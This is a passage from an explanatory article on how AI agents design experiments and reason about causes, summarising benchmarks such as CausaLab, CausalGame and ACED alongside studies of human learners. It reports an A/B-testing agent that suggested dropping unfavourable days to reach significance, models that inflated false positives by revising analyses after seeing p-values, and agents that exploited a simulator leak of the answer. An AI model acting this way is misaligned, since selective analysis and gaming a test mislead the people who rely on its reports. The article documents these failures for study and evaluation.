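| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.7 | 35.0 | 29.6 |
| Random graphs | 23.6 | 35.0 | 25.0 |
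| GPT-5.4 | 22.9 | 36.3 | 19.3 |

The PC algorithm, a classical method, tests which variables remain associated when others are held constant in the data. This shows which pairs are directly linked and the direction of some links. Deb and colleagues added a simple rule for finding the remaining directions. The program picks the variable with the most links of unknown direction, sets it three units above its average, and identifies the neighbours that shift as its effects.

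Random graphs score as high as 23.6% because the true graphs are dense. A random graph links half of all pairs on average and gets the direction right half the time, so it finds a quarter of the true arrows. In the five-variable graphs, 6 of the 10 pairs are linked, so about 30% of randomly drawn arrows are correct. If only 2 pairs were linked, about 10% would be correct. When Deb and colleagues generated sparser graphs, the random score dropped to 16.9%. GPT-5.4's score of 22.9% is therefore not evidence that it learned anything about direction from the data. Sonnet did beat random graphs, but by a modest margin.

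Interventions raised the PC algorithm's score but did not raise Sonnet's. The algorithm went from 13.6% to 42.7%, partly because it leaves a direction unassigned when observations can't determine it. Sonnet scored 36.1% from observations alone and 31.7% when it could also intervene. With only eight graphs at each difficulty level, the drop may be due to chance, but an agent that chose its interventions well and interpreted the results correctly should have gained a lot. Sonnet beat the algorithm at the two levels with the fewest and noisiest samples, where the algorithm's independence tests are least reliable.

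### What to hold fixed

Suppose a hypothetical greenhouse waters its plants automatically. Each extra degree of heat (X) makes the system supply one more litre of water (M), and each litre raises the yield (Y) by 2 kg. The heat itself lowers the yield by 2 kg. A grower who turns up the heating by one degree will measure

total effect of X = 1 × 2 − 2 = 0

No number of samples will show that heat matters, because the two effects cancel. If the grower keeps the watering constant and then turns up the heating, the yield falls by 2 kg.

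The zero result is all the grower needs if the automatic system stays on. But if they can change both variables, they can keep the greenhouse cool and add water by hand, which they had no reason to try after the first experiment.

Exact cancellation is rare. It is more common to mistake an indirect cause for a direct one. If heat didn't harm the plants, the uncontrolled experiment would show a gain of 2 kg per degree, and heat would look like a direct cause of the yield even though it affects the yield only through the water.

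*Causal Discovery Bench* tested whether a model can tell the two kinds of evidence apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a set of observations and one experiment on each candidate cause, and it could buy more data. It named exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems when the experiments held the other candidates fixed, but in only 9 of the same 15 when the experiments left them free. With so few systems, the difference could partly be chance, but the model evidently did not make up for the weaker evidence, even though it could have bought more data.

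In another 15 runs, the researchers showed Sonnet the complete causal graph and asked only for the size of each effect. Sonnet ran no controlled experiments, even though the graph showed exactly which variables to hold fixed. This was not necessarily a mistake, because observations with the right adjustment would also have given correct estimates.

The omission matters more in graphs with mediators, where uncontrolled experiments accounted for 44% of the errors. They accounted for only 1% in graphs without mediators, where the total and direct effects are the same.

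### How people choose interventions

People often leave out the same experiment. *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (Bramley, Dayan and colleagues, 2016) analysed three studies in which 370 people in total investigated on-screen systems of three or four components. Participants could switch each component on, switch it off or leave it free, and then watched which of the free ones became active. After every test, they drew arrows to show which components they thought affected which others. The links sometimes failed, and components sometimes came on by themselves.

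Even these systems have many possible graphs, 25 with three variables and 543 with four. The participants' tests were clearly more informative than random ones, but clearly less so than those of an ideal learner, who picks the test with the highest expected information gain.

People most often tested a system by switching one component on and leaving the rest free. An ideal learner starts the same way, because this test reveals everything the component affects, directly or indirectly. The ideal learner later moves to controlled tests, but people adapted much less. In the first study, the share of tests that simply switched on one component fell only from 78% at the start to 73% at the end.

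This habit makes it hard to recognise a chain. Suppose X activates M and M activates Y, and the learner wonders whether X also activates Y directly. In the first study a link worked 80% of the time, and a component came on by itself 10% of the time. The noisy-OR formula then gives the chance that Y comes on:

| | Chain only | Chain plus a direct link from X to Y |
|---|---|---|
| X on, M left free | 0.69 | 0.94 |
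| X on, M held off | 0.10 | 0.82 |

Y will probably come on under either graph if M is left free, but under only one of them if M is held off. If both graphs are equally likely beforehand, holding M off provides about four times as much information on average (0.42 bits against 0.11).

Participants often did not run this test. They were least accurate on chains, where their most common error in the third study was adding the direct link. Bramley and colleagues suggest that people keep one graph in mind and reconsider one link at a time. On this account, learners have a reason to hold M off only once they have drawn the links through it, because only then do they see that M could carry the effect.

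That explanation doesn't cover Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran no controlled experiments even when it was given the graph. People do use controlled tests under some conditions. In the third study, where participants weren't told how reliable the links were, 38% of tests switched one component on and another off, compared with 12% on similar problems in the second study. The third study also used university students, while the second recruited from an online work platform, so the reason for the difference is uncertain.

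People in these studies also had a mild preference for confirming what they already believed. In the second study, they switched on a component 49% of the time if they believed it had effects, and 30% of the time if they believed it had none. In the third, students explained their tests in writing. Most began by asking what a component could affect, then tested particular links, and towards the end more often checked the graph they had drawn. Students who tested with one of these aims scored about 13 to 14.5 out of 21, compared with 10.2 for those who tested at random or had lost track.

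An inefficient test of one system may still be worthwhile if it helps the learner understand similar systems. *Actively learning to learn causal relationships* (2022) proposes that people choose interventions partly to learn how a type of machine responds to its causes, which makes their tests of the next machine more efficient. Such tests would look wasteful if compared with the choices of an ideal learner who cares only about the current system.

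### How many samples to buy

For an experiment with two equal groups, the usual rule is

n = 16σ²/δ² per group

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome within a group, and δ is the smallest difference the investigator wants to detect. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.5, n is 64, for a total of 128 samples.

The number 16 comes from two conventions, a 5% significance level and 80% power. The difference between two group averages has a standard error of √(2σ²/n), and an observed difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. Power is the chance that a real effect passes this threshold, and 80% power requires the true difference to be 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives 15.7σ²/δ², which statisticians round up to 16.

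Detecting a difference δ half as large takes four times as many samples. A stronger intervention can therefore save money by producing a larger difference. If the response is linear, changing X by two units instead of one doubles δ and needs only a quarter of the samples. But real responses often level off or reverse at high doses. In Chen and colleagues' systems where only a middle dose worked, Claude Opus 5.5 found a repair 37% of the time.

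Holding other variables fixed also reduces the number of samples needed. In the greenhouse, suppose the yield has a standard deviation of 1 kg when heat and water are both constant, and the water supply varies independently of the heat with a standard deviation of 1 litre. Each litre changes the yield by 2 kg, so letting the water vary adds 2² × 1 = 4 to the variance of the yield, raising it from 1 to 5. Detecting a difference of 0.5 kg then takes 320 samples per group instead of 64.

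The rule applies to one test, and an investigation usually involves several. With five real causes and 80% power for each, the chance of detecting all five is only 0.8⁵ = 33%. If ten variables have no effect and each is tested at the 5% threshold, the chance of wrongly declaring at least one a cause is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%. The scripted statistician in *Causal Discovery Bench* divided the 5% threshold by the number of tests to limit these false positives.

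When the number of measurements is fixed, each repeat leaves one fewer for new candidates. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) simulated a laboratory looking for the best of 160,000 protein variants with 60 noisy measurements. On artificial data, a basic scripted strategy did well when it used 24% of its measurements on variants it had already measured, and a more sophisticated one did well at 38%. Three of the five language models devoted a far larger share to repeats: 75% for Claude Opus 4.7, 91% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 94% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14% and often chose a winner it had measured only once.

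The three models still repeated at least half of their measurements when every reading was exact, so caution about noise doesn't explain the heavy repetition. They seem to have run out of new candidates to try. A running summary of their results hardly changed their behaviour, while a list of untried candidates reduced the repeats in all three. The list had the largest effect on data from a real protein, where Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 without it had tried an average of only four and two different variants per campaign, respectively. Better candidates may therefore help an agent that keeps re-measuring more than advice about statistics would.

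### When to stop

The sample-size rule assumes that the investigator looks at the result once, at the planned end. An agent that checks after every batch and stops at the first significant result gets more chances to be fooled. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the risk of declaring a useless treatment effective when the threshold stays at 5% for every look:

| Looks at the data | Risk of a false positive |
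|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

The risk of a false positive rises more slowly with repeated looks than with separate experiments, because each look includes the earlier data, but it still approaches certainty as the looks continue. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* also points out that someone who keeps testing indefinitely will eventually get a significant result for a treatment that does nothing.

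An agent that checks its results repeatedly can control the risk of a false positive by fixing the number of samples beforehand or by using a method designed for repeated checks. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) describes p-values that keep this risk at the chosen level whenever the user decides to stop, so an agent can end an experiment early if the result is clear and continue if it is not.

Trying several analyses of the same data produces more false positives, as does checking the results several times. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), 11 language models analysed experiments in which the treatment had no effect. When the models could revise their analyses over ten rounds while seeing the resulting estimate and p-value, they reported a significant effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments, about twice the expected 5%. When they had to commit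 to an analysis before seeing each new batch of data, the rate was 5.4% to 7.9%. The models and the number of rounds were the same, so the improvement came from committing to the analysis first.

Users can push an agent in the same direction. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that helps staff with A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly chosen users. Some users asked it to find any seven-day period with a significant result. (A four-week test contains 22 seven-day periods.) In a number of sessions, the agent itself suggested leaving out unfavourable days. Ordinary code computed all the numbers in its reports, but selecting days this way could still make the conclusion wrong. Meta now audits completed sessions for such searches and for experiments extended after someone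 saw the results. Daley and colleagues recommend that people debugging a system look wherever they like, but base the decision to launch on measures and a duration fixed in advance.

The opposite risk is stopping too early, which also depends on the budget. When Chen and colleagues cut the number of experiments from 15 to 8, the share of systems that Claude Opus 5.5 repaired fell by 13 percentage points, though this could be chance. With 30 experiments, the share that it both repaired and explained correctly rose by 13 points.

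### Poor experiments or unused data?

*Causal Discovery Bench* assigns each wrong answer about a variable to the first step where the agent went wrong. In the linear systems, 94.4% of these errors, the figure mentioned earlier, arose in the design of the experiments: the agent never tested the variable, tested it without holding the others fixed, or collected too few samples. In the nonlinear systems, the share was 84.5%. The researchers conclude that agents can interpret evidence but cannot produce useful evidence themselves.

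That conclusion depends heavily on what counts as evidence. The main analysis excludes observations, but every variable in these systems is visible, so a regression on enough observations also identifies the direct causes. In an appendix, the researchers ran that regression on the data each agent had collected. The table compares the two ways of counting across the 3,643 errors with surviving data.

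| Where the agent first went wrong | Only experiments count (%) | Observations count too (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never tested the variable | 62.3 | 19.2 |
| Tested it without holding the others fixed | 20.5 | 1.0 |
| Ran a controlled test with too few samples | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Had the evidence but did not draw the right answer from it | 2.4 | 65.0 |
| Still undecided when it answered | 3.6 | 3.6 |

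The share of design errors drops from 94.0% to 31.3%. (The 94.0% differs slightly from the headline figure because some runs had no surviving data.) On the second count, the typical agent had collected the data it needed but never ran the regression. The researchers treat this count as an upper bound on the credit agents deserve, since the agents did not do the analysis. But failing to analyse data is a different fault from failing to collect them, and it is easier to fix.

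Regression also needed less money here. A script that ran it on observations alone found exactly the right causes in 98.7% of trials with a fifth of the default budget. Six language models, usually with more money, did so in 33% of 48 runs. But a hidden confounder could make the regression wrong where a controlled experiment would still be right, so an agent that relied on regression would do worse in many real investigations.

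The 94.4% figure also mainly reflects one model. In the breakdown by model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 2,876 of the errors, and the three others listed made 215 together. Design errors made up a similar share of their errors, at 86% to 97%.

### Money, tools, caps and instructions

A larger budget helped, but mostly by allowing more tests of the same kind. When the researchers multiplied the budget by 125, the share of linear systems in which the agent found exactly the right causes rose from 17% to 78%. The increase also eliminated errors about variables the agent had never tested. Of the few errors that remained, 81% came from experiments that did not hold the other variables fixed. Even with the largest budget, the agent ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of runs.

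Giving the agent four basic statistical tools at the smallest budget helped more than increasing the budget 125-fold without them. This fits the second way of counting errors, because the tools let the agent use observations that take little of the budget and that it would otherwise have left unanalysed. In the benchmark by Deb and colleagues, however, tools for correlation and independence tests lowered the scores of both models, which then intervened less and submitted fewer arrows. The task may explain the difference, because Deb and colleagues score the direction of every arrow, which correlations often can't determine.

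Limiting how many samples the agent could buy at once also raised the success rate, from 21% to 64%, and increased the share of runs with a controlled experiment from 22% to 73%. The best limit was 7 samples, close to the 6.6 that the sample-size rule gives for these systems. Such a limit stops an agent from spending most of its budget on one oversized test. However, the researchers could calculate it because they knew the noise and the smallest possible effect. An investigator of a real system would first have to estimate both, for example from a small pilot sample.

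The other successful remedy was to put a five-step procedure in the prompt. With it, three models that had never run a controlled experiment on their own ran between 2.7 and 4.5 per system, and they found exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of cases. GPT-6 Astra reached 100% without the procedure. The researchers infer that instructions can produce the behaviour but not the ability. Their own figures support a more favourable view of the instructions, because two other models that ran controlled experiments unprompted reached only 60% and 53%, less than two of the three instructed models.

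In the nonlinear systems, an agent has to estimate a curve, and comparing two doses reveals only the average slope between them. The instructions for these systems therefore also told agents to try at least four doses of each cause. These instructions raised the typical share of controlled experiments from 54% to 97% and reduced the typical error in the curves by about a quarter. Among the weaker models, Qwen3.7 Plus improved the most, and its error fell from 0.60 to 0.16, where 0 is perfect. GPT-6 Astra's error without instructions was 0.05.

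Giving the agents more tools did not always improve their results. A single curve-fitting tool reduced the typical error from 0.094 to 0.076, but the error was 0.102 with a set of sixteen tools that included it. A script did better than the agents at every budget. It found exactly the right causes in 82% of nonlinear systems at the smallest budget and 97% at the largest, compared with 10% and 73% for the agents.

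## Checking whether a good decision rests on a correct causal model

In *ACED*, the script that ranked controls by correlation had no causal model, yet it repaired almost as many systems as the best agent. Chen and colleagues report that the script did badly at naming the mechanism behind the fault. An agent can also succeed through trial and error, because the task is too easy, or because it found the answer somewhere. These successes look the same until the situation changes and the agent has to work out what to do next.

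Researchers who built the system can check the agent's causal model as well as the outcome of its decision. They can compare the agent's stated graph and equations with the true ones, test the agent on a new case governed by the same equations, or read its explanation of why its decision should work.

### Two crystals with the same equations

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the first two of these checks. An agent receives a few measurement records and two imaginary crystals. It can adjust the properties of the first crystal, such as its temperature, and see how the other properties and the resonance frequency respond. It must then predict the frequency of the second crystal, whose other properties it can read but not change. Both crystals obey the same hidden equations, which are new in every run, so remembered facts about real crystals don't help. At each step, the agent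 also writes down its current causal graph and its equation for the frequency, and a program grades them.

Suppose the hidden equations are:

- conductivity = 5 + 3 × temperature
- frequency = 20 + 2 × temperature + conductivity

If the second crystal has a temperature of 10 and a conductivity of 35, its frequency is 20 + 20 + 35 = 75. The agent can calculate this from the second equation alone. But it needs both equations to predict how the frequency changes when somebody raises the temperature by one degree. The direct effect is +2, and the total effect is +5.

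An intervention in CausaLab replaces only the constant in a variable's equation, so the variable still depends on its causes, unlike under do(X=x). If the agent sets conductivity to 50 while the temperature is 10, the conductivity becomes 80 because the temperature still adds 30, and it will rise again if the agent later raises the temperature. The agent therefore can't hold a mediator fixed by setting it once. It has to readjust the setting after every change or separate the effects by calculation.

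The table shows how GPT-5.2, at its high reasoning setting, did on systems with six variables. The graph score is the F1 score from the previous section, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Evidence | Correct predictions | Graph score | Stated links that were right | True links found | Score for the numbers in the frequency equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 observations | 92% | 0.47 | 100% | 32% | 1.00 |
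| 5 observations, 20 interventions | 80% | 0.80 | 89% | 78% | 0.96 |
| 20 interventions | 82% | 0.31 | 33% | 30% | 0.39 |

Every link GPT-5.2 stated in the first row was right, and so was its frequency equation, although Yang and colleagues treat the row as evidence that correct predictions often don't reflect a correct mechanism. GPT-5.2 left out links among the other properties, which it didn't need for the prediction and which observations alone often can't settle. It could therefore predict the second crystal's frequency, but it hadn't learned enough to work out the total effect of changing one of the crystal's properties. The interventions supplied most of the missing links. The drop from 92% to 80% may be partly due to chance, since each figure comes from about 50 systems.

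The third row is odd because an agent with a mostly wrong equation should not predict 82% of frequencies correctly. On four-variable systems with three interventions and no observations, GPT-5.2 got every prediction right, but its frequency equation scored only 0.34. The written hypotheses in these runs probably did not match the equations the model used.

GPT-5-mini's results are better evidence of a real gap. When Yang and colleagues kept the same four-variable graphs but added squared terms to the equations, its prediction accuracy fell from 48% to 24%. The links it stated were as reliable as before, but its score for the numbers in the frequency equation fell from 0.59 to 0.25. In another test, when they gave it the results of a well-chosen series of interventions instead of letting it choose its own, its prediction accuracy rose from 48% to 90%, while its graph score fell slightly, from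 0.79 to 0.73.

### Stopping before checking

GPT-5-mini usually stopped with about half of its interventions unused, in both successful and failed runs. In the failed runs, its final hypothesis often contradicted measurements it had already made. Yang and colleagues tried requiring the agent to check its hypothesis against all its data before answering. On four-variable systems, this raised correct predictions from 48% to 60%, or six more systems out of 50. The improvement could be due to chance, but the check takes little extra work.

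A hypothesis that passes can still be wrong, because several graphs may fit the same data. On four-variable systems, GPT-5.2 predicted 94% of frequencies correctly, but the researchers counted an average of 3.6 graphs that its experiments could not distinguish.

### Drones that never came back

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent misleading evidence. The agent designs drones by choosing how much armour to put on parts such as the engine, wings and antenna. It can fly 200 test drones in up to ten batches, then submits one design, which the simulator flies 1,000 times. A language model also marks the agent's written explanation.

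In the antenna scenario, a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone. The best design leaves the antenna without armour, so that storms destroy it early in the flight. The agent starts with records of earlier flights, but only of drones that survived. Most of these drones have damaged antennas, so extra armour for the antenna seems sensible.

A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 drones shows how the records mislead:

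| | Flew | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Antenna broken by a storm | 500 | 450 (90%) |
| Antenna working | 500 | 200 (40%) |

Of the 650 surviving drones, 450 (69%) have broken antennas, compared with half of the whole fleet. If new armour kept every antenna working, survival would fall from 65% to 40%. If storms broke every antenna, survival would rise to 90%. Calculating these rates also requires the number of lost drones, which data on the survivors alone doesn't include.

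This is selection bias, and survival is also a collider. A drone with a working antenna is more likely to need something else, such as strong body armour, to survive, so the two will occur together among the survivors even if the designers chose them independently.

The full table would still leave one question open, because the storms themselves might protect drones by making them harder to see. The agent can answer that question by varying the antenna's armour and comparing batches flown in similar weather.

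Two published runs show how agents dealt with the trap. GPT-OSS-120B first increased the antenna's armour, and 6 of 10 drones survived. It then hypothesised that the antenna was giving the drones away and removed the armour, and 17 of 20 survived. Its final design had a survival rate of 82.5%. MiMo-V2-Flash also increased the antenna's armour, and only 9 of 20 drones survived. It responded by adding armour to other parts, never tried an unarmoured antenna, and ended with a survival rate of 53.2%. GPT-OSS-120B's hypothesis was correct, but the difference between 6 of 10 and 17 of 20 could easily arise by chance. Prior knowledge of radio antennas probably helped it as much as the test did.

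Across all 30 models and the basic versions of two scenarios, survival averaged 63.8% when models received records of survivors only and 72.5% when they received balanced records. With no records, survival was about 4 percentage points higher than with the survivor-only records.

### High survival and low marks

Claude Opus 4.5, the best model across all 14 scenarios, averaged 68.0% survival. The researchers put the best possible rates at 78% to 85%, depending on the scenario, and conclude that no model reasons reliably about causes.

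Scores varied widely around that average. In two scenarios, conditions change between the tests and the final flights, and no model averaged more than 35% in either. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 74% across the other scenarios. In the six antenna scenarios, GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting averaged 81%, close to the stated optimum of 82%. Grok 4.1 Fast reached 93% in one of them, so the stated optimum can't be the true limit there.

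The explanations got much lower marks. The judges looked for the true mechanism, the false association that the scenario sets up, and a causal chain with a way to test it. On each of these, 5% to 7% of sessions received full credit and 87% to 92% received none. In the antenna scenarios, better designs tended to come with better explanations. The average mark for naming the mechanism rose from 0.05 out of 1 in the sessions with the lowest survival to 0.42 in those with the highest.

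The link disappeared in a second group of scenarios, which have a hidden confounder. The zone where a drone flies determines both its altitude and the level of electromagnetic interference. Interference causes the losses, but the agent sees only that drones at low altitude are lost more often. The researchers based this on early cholera statistics, in which high ground seemed to protect people from a disease that was actually caused by contaminated water lower down. The intended solution is a shield and a signal filter. But a design with maximum armour on every part survives about 78% of the time in four of these six scenarios, which is enough to win. The 30 models averaged between 60% and 71%. Winning in these scenarios therefore doesn't show that a model found the confounder.

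Some early successes came from a leak in the simulator's interface, which accidentally revealed the name of the hidden scenario. Agents repeated that name in 20% to 62% of their reports, depending on the model, and access to it raised survival in those trials by an average of 18.5 percentage points. The results above come from trials run after the researchers fixed the leak.

### Can a judge recognise understanding?

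Three language models marked the CausalGame explanations. Their agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.61 to 0.64 on the causal criteria and at least 0.85 on the others, such as whether the agent cited numbers. The researchers attribute the lower figures to the large number of zeros. This is plausible, because a few disagreements can lower the agreement score sharply when very few explanations get credit. However, judges can agree and still be wrong, and the researchers do not report a comparison with human markers.

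There are two other reasons to treat the 5% to 7% with caution. In one of the three published marking records, the judge gave zero for all the causal criteria because it had not received the description of the true mechanism. Also, in the printed instructions, agents are told to maximise survival but not that their explanations will be marked, so an agent may have understood more than it wrote down.

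The marks do carry some information. Among sessions where 75% to 85% of test drones survived, those with full causal credit did 3 points better in the final flights than in the tests, while the rest did 4.5 points worse. This suggests that agents without a causal explanation more often picked a design that had been lucky in a small test.

Examining the agent's actions requires no judge, but the actions also need interpretation. In 74% of 504 antenna sessions, the agent tried at most two settings for at least one part. The researchers count this as a failure to explore, but a controlled experiment on one part of the antenna requires keeping the others constant. The agent made a clearer mistake in 9.7% of sessions, when it tested an antenna with little armour and then submitted a design with much more.

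In the repair task in *ACED*, the agent has to name the signal that reveals the hidden cause, list the misleading correlates, and state whether each relevant control helps or harms. A program marks these answers, which avoids free-text marking. Across 12 models, 55% of the working repairs came with a correct account. The newer GPT-6 models did much better. GPT-6 Astra repaired 50% of the systems in its first run, and both repaired and correctly explained 41%. The corresponding figures were 50% and 43% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and 39% and 17% for Claude Opus 5.5. An account can fail for omitting a misleading correlate even when the omission doesn't make the repair any worse, so these figures understate how often the agent understood what mattered for the repair.

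In another part of *ACED*, a language model judged which steps of a run had produced adequate evidence. It agreed with a human on 85% of 48 steps, compared with about 53% expected by chance. That level of agreement is reasonable for comparing groups of runs, but too low to settle a dispute about a single run.

### How much of the mechanism does an agent need?

*Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) cites a result by Richens and colleagues that an agent must learn a model of its world to reach sufficiently varied multi-step goals. The paper argues that an agent with a particular task needs feedback from its environment but doesn't have to reconstruct it. The two claims are compatible. For example, a hospital that is only choosing between two drugs can run a trial and pick the better one without knowing how either works. It needs to know more if the patients change or if it wants to combine the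 drugs.

One of the CausalGame scenarios with changing conditions makes this concrete. Armour on the antenna helps in storms and does harm in calm weather. According to the game's formula, leaving aside a small bonus for engine armour, a drone with an armour value of 30 survives 98% of storms and 2% of calm flights. With no armour, the figures are reversed. Storms occur on 70% of the test flights but only 30% of the final ones:

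| | Test flights | Final flights |
|---|---|---|
| Armour 30 | 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.69 | 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.31 |
| No armour | 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.31 | 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.98 = 0.69 |

The 30 models averaged 25%, roughly what an agent gets by submitting the design that did best in its tests. An agent that knew how armour works in each of the two kinds of weather could calculate the best design for any mix of them, but it would also need to know that the mix was going to change. Without that information, the armoured design is the right choice, so a low score is not evidence of poor causal reasoning.

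Writing down the mechanism may also help with prediction. In *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), a language model proposed explicit models of the mechanism, and these predicted the results of interventions better than a language model that forecast directly from earlier results. The explicit models also used numerical fitting and simulation, so this extra computation may explain some of the advantage.

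Researchers can ask an agent what it has learned about its environment. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked 1,967 questions about 30 environments and found that an agent's success at a task was often a poor guide to how well it understood its environment.

### Checks for a claim of causal competence

- Try the task with a simple rule, such as maximum armour everywhere, and with no data at all. On the main causal questions in *ACED*, models that guessed without data were right 38% to 58% of the time. A graph score needs a comparison with random graphs, as in the benchmark by Deb and colleagues.
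- Ask for the effect of an action the agent has not tried, and include at least one action that should change nothing.
- Change the conditions, tell the agent what has changed, and see whether it revises its decision correctly.
- Tell the agent in advance that its causal account will count, and ask for it in a form that a program can mark.
- Compare the stated graph and equations with the agent's own data and with its final decision.
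- Search the logs for any sign that the agent had access to the answer.
- Repeat the test. GPT-6.1 Sol both repaired and explained 43%, 22% and 31% of the same *ACED* systems in three runs.

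## Learning from one's own earlier actions

Before each new step, a language model agent reads a record of its earlier actions and their results in its prompt. Only the results are evidence about the environment. But a language model first learns to predict text written by people, whose actions often reveal something they knew, so it may treat its own actions as evidence too.

### Two boxes and one prize

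Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues explain the problem with a small game in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert plays many times, always knowing where the prize is. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

The model then plays by itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it predicts that the expert would open each box with probability 1/2. It picks box 1 at random and opens it.

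Write θ for the box with the prize and A for the box that the player opens. If the model reads its own choice as it would read the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ=1 | A=1) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

The model now assigns a probability of 1 to finding the prize, and it would have done the same if it had picked box 2. This is self-delusion, the error of treating one's own action as evidence about unknown facts.

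The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention. The prize's location affects which box the expert opens, but it can't affect a random pick. So do(A=1) removes the arrow from θ to A, and the probability that the prize is in box 1 stays at 1/2. The adjustment formula then gives

P(prize | do(A=1)) = Σθ P(prize | θ, A=1) P(θ) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

The location of the prize is a confounder, like severity in the hospital example. You can't detect the mistake from the records, because every box the expert opened contained a prize. The zero in the last formula has to come from knowing how the game works.

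The correct treatment also depends on the graph. If an assistant put the prize into whichever box the player chose, choosing box 1 would mean the prize was there. If the player can see the prize before choosing, both calculations give the same answer, because the choice adds nothing to what the player already knows.

### How the error grows

Ortega and colleagues also describe a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert knows which arm is best but pulls it only 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. A model that knows these probabilities, but not which arm is best, imitates the expert for 20 rounds.

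If the model treats its own pulls as if the expert had made them, each pull of an arm multiplies the odds that this arm is the best by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the arm doesn't pay, the odds then fall by a factor of 0.75/0.25 = 3, so the pull still doubles them overall. A model that treats its pulls as interventions leaves out the factor of 6 and learns only from whether the arm paid.

The table shows the probability that each model gives to an arm after pulling it several times in a row without a payout.

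| Failed pulls | Own pulls treated as evidence | Own pulls treated as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.001 |

Each failed pull makes the deluded model more confident in the arm, so it pulls that arm more often and adds more false evidence. Playing longer usually doesn't help, because once the model favours a wrong arm, the false evidence from its pulls outweighs the true evidence from the payouts.

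Ortega and colleagues show three deluded runs and three runs with interventions. In one deluded run, the model settled on the best arm. In another, it pulled a wrong arm 19 times out of 20 and won only 5 times, and in the third it pulled a different wrong arm 14 times. In all three runs with interventions, the model found the best arm and pulled it at least four times in the last five rounds.

These runs are illustrative, and they are more extreme than the stated probabilities would usually produce. Even a model that was certain of its arm should pull it only 60% of the time, as the expert does. One run contains 18 identical pulls in a row, which would happen about once in 10,000 attempts at that rate. The calculation in the table doesn't depend on the runs.

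### A teacher who corrects the model

The proposed remedy, which Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, changes how the model trains:

1. The expert learns the hidden fact, such as which arm is best, but the model does not.
2. The model predicts what the expert would do and draws its own action from that prediction. The environment responds to the model's action.
3. The expert reveals what they would have done, and training moves the model's prediction towards it.

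The history the model reads during training therefore contains its own uninformed actions. These actions carry no information about the hidden fact, so a model that minimises its prediction errors learns not to use them as evidence. It learns to predict the results as usual.

The method assumes that an expert who knows the hidden facts is available throughout training and can respond to any situation the model reaches. It also assumes that the model is flexible enough to learn the correct predictions. Recordings of experts are not enough, however many there are. If the model opens box 1 where the recorded expert opened box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. A different recording that starts with box 1 doesn't show this either, because it comes from a game in which the prize was in box 1. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem.

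Text from the web consists largely of such recordings, since writers know things they don't write down. A chatbot would also have to keep track of who wrote each word, because only words from the user are evidence. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be small when the observations reveal most of the hidden facts.

### Retraining on the model's own actions

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, argue that a model can do without the expert if it trains further on its own actions and their results. They tested this on a padlock with 15 switches. The first ten switches had the same correct settings in every game, while the other five varied. The training records came from experts who knew the whole code, so the padlock always opened. A small transformer trained on these records learned to expect its own guesses to open the padlock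 too.

Douglas and colleagues measured the error in the model's predictions of success, where 0 is perfect. After further training on its own games, with failures labelled as such, the error fell from 1.39 to 0.18. But the model found the code only slightly more often, in 17.1% of games instead of 16.3%. The expert records still helped, since a model that learned only from random play found the code in 0.05% of games.

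A related error concerns the agent's future actions. In a card game, the player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. If players choose at random, those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, so two thirds of the winners started with a heart.

A model that imitates these winners will also start with a heart two-thirds of the time. Yet if it started with a diamond, it would then play two more diamonds and be certain to win. It chooses its first card as if a less competent player were going to choose the others. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence.

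Retraining the model on its own wins gradually corrects it. The odds of a first diamond double with each round, so the probability goes from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that this retraining converges to an optimal strategy, provided the original model gives every action some chance. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised a small model's average score (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw) from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first.

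### Evidence from language models

Reinforcement learning, now a standard part of building chatbots and agents, trains a model on its own outputs and rewards the successful ones. If Douglas and colleagues are right, it should reduce self-delusion. Their hypothetical example of self-delusion is a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper, guesses "Maxwell", and then treats Maxwell as the established author in the rest of its answer. However, they did not test language models, and direct evidence is scarce.

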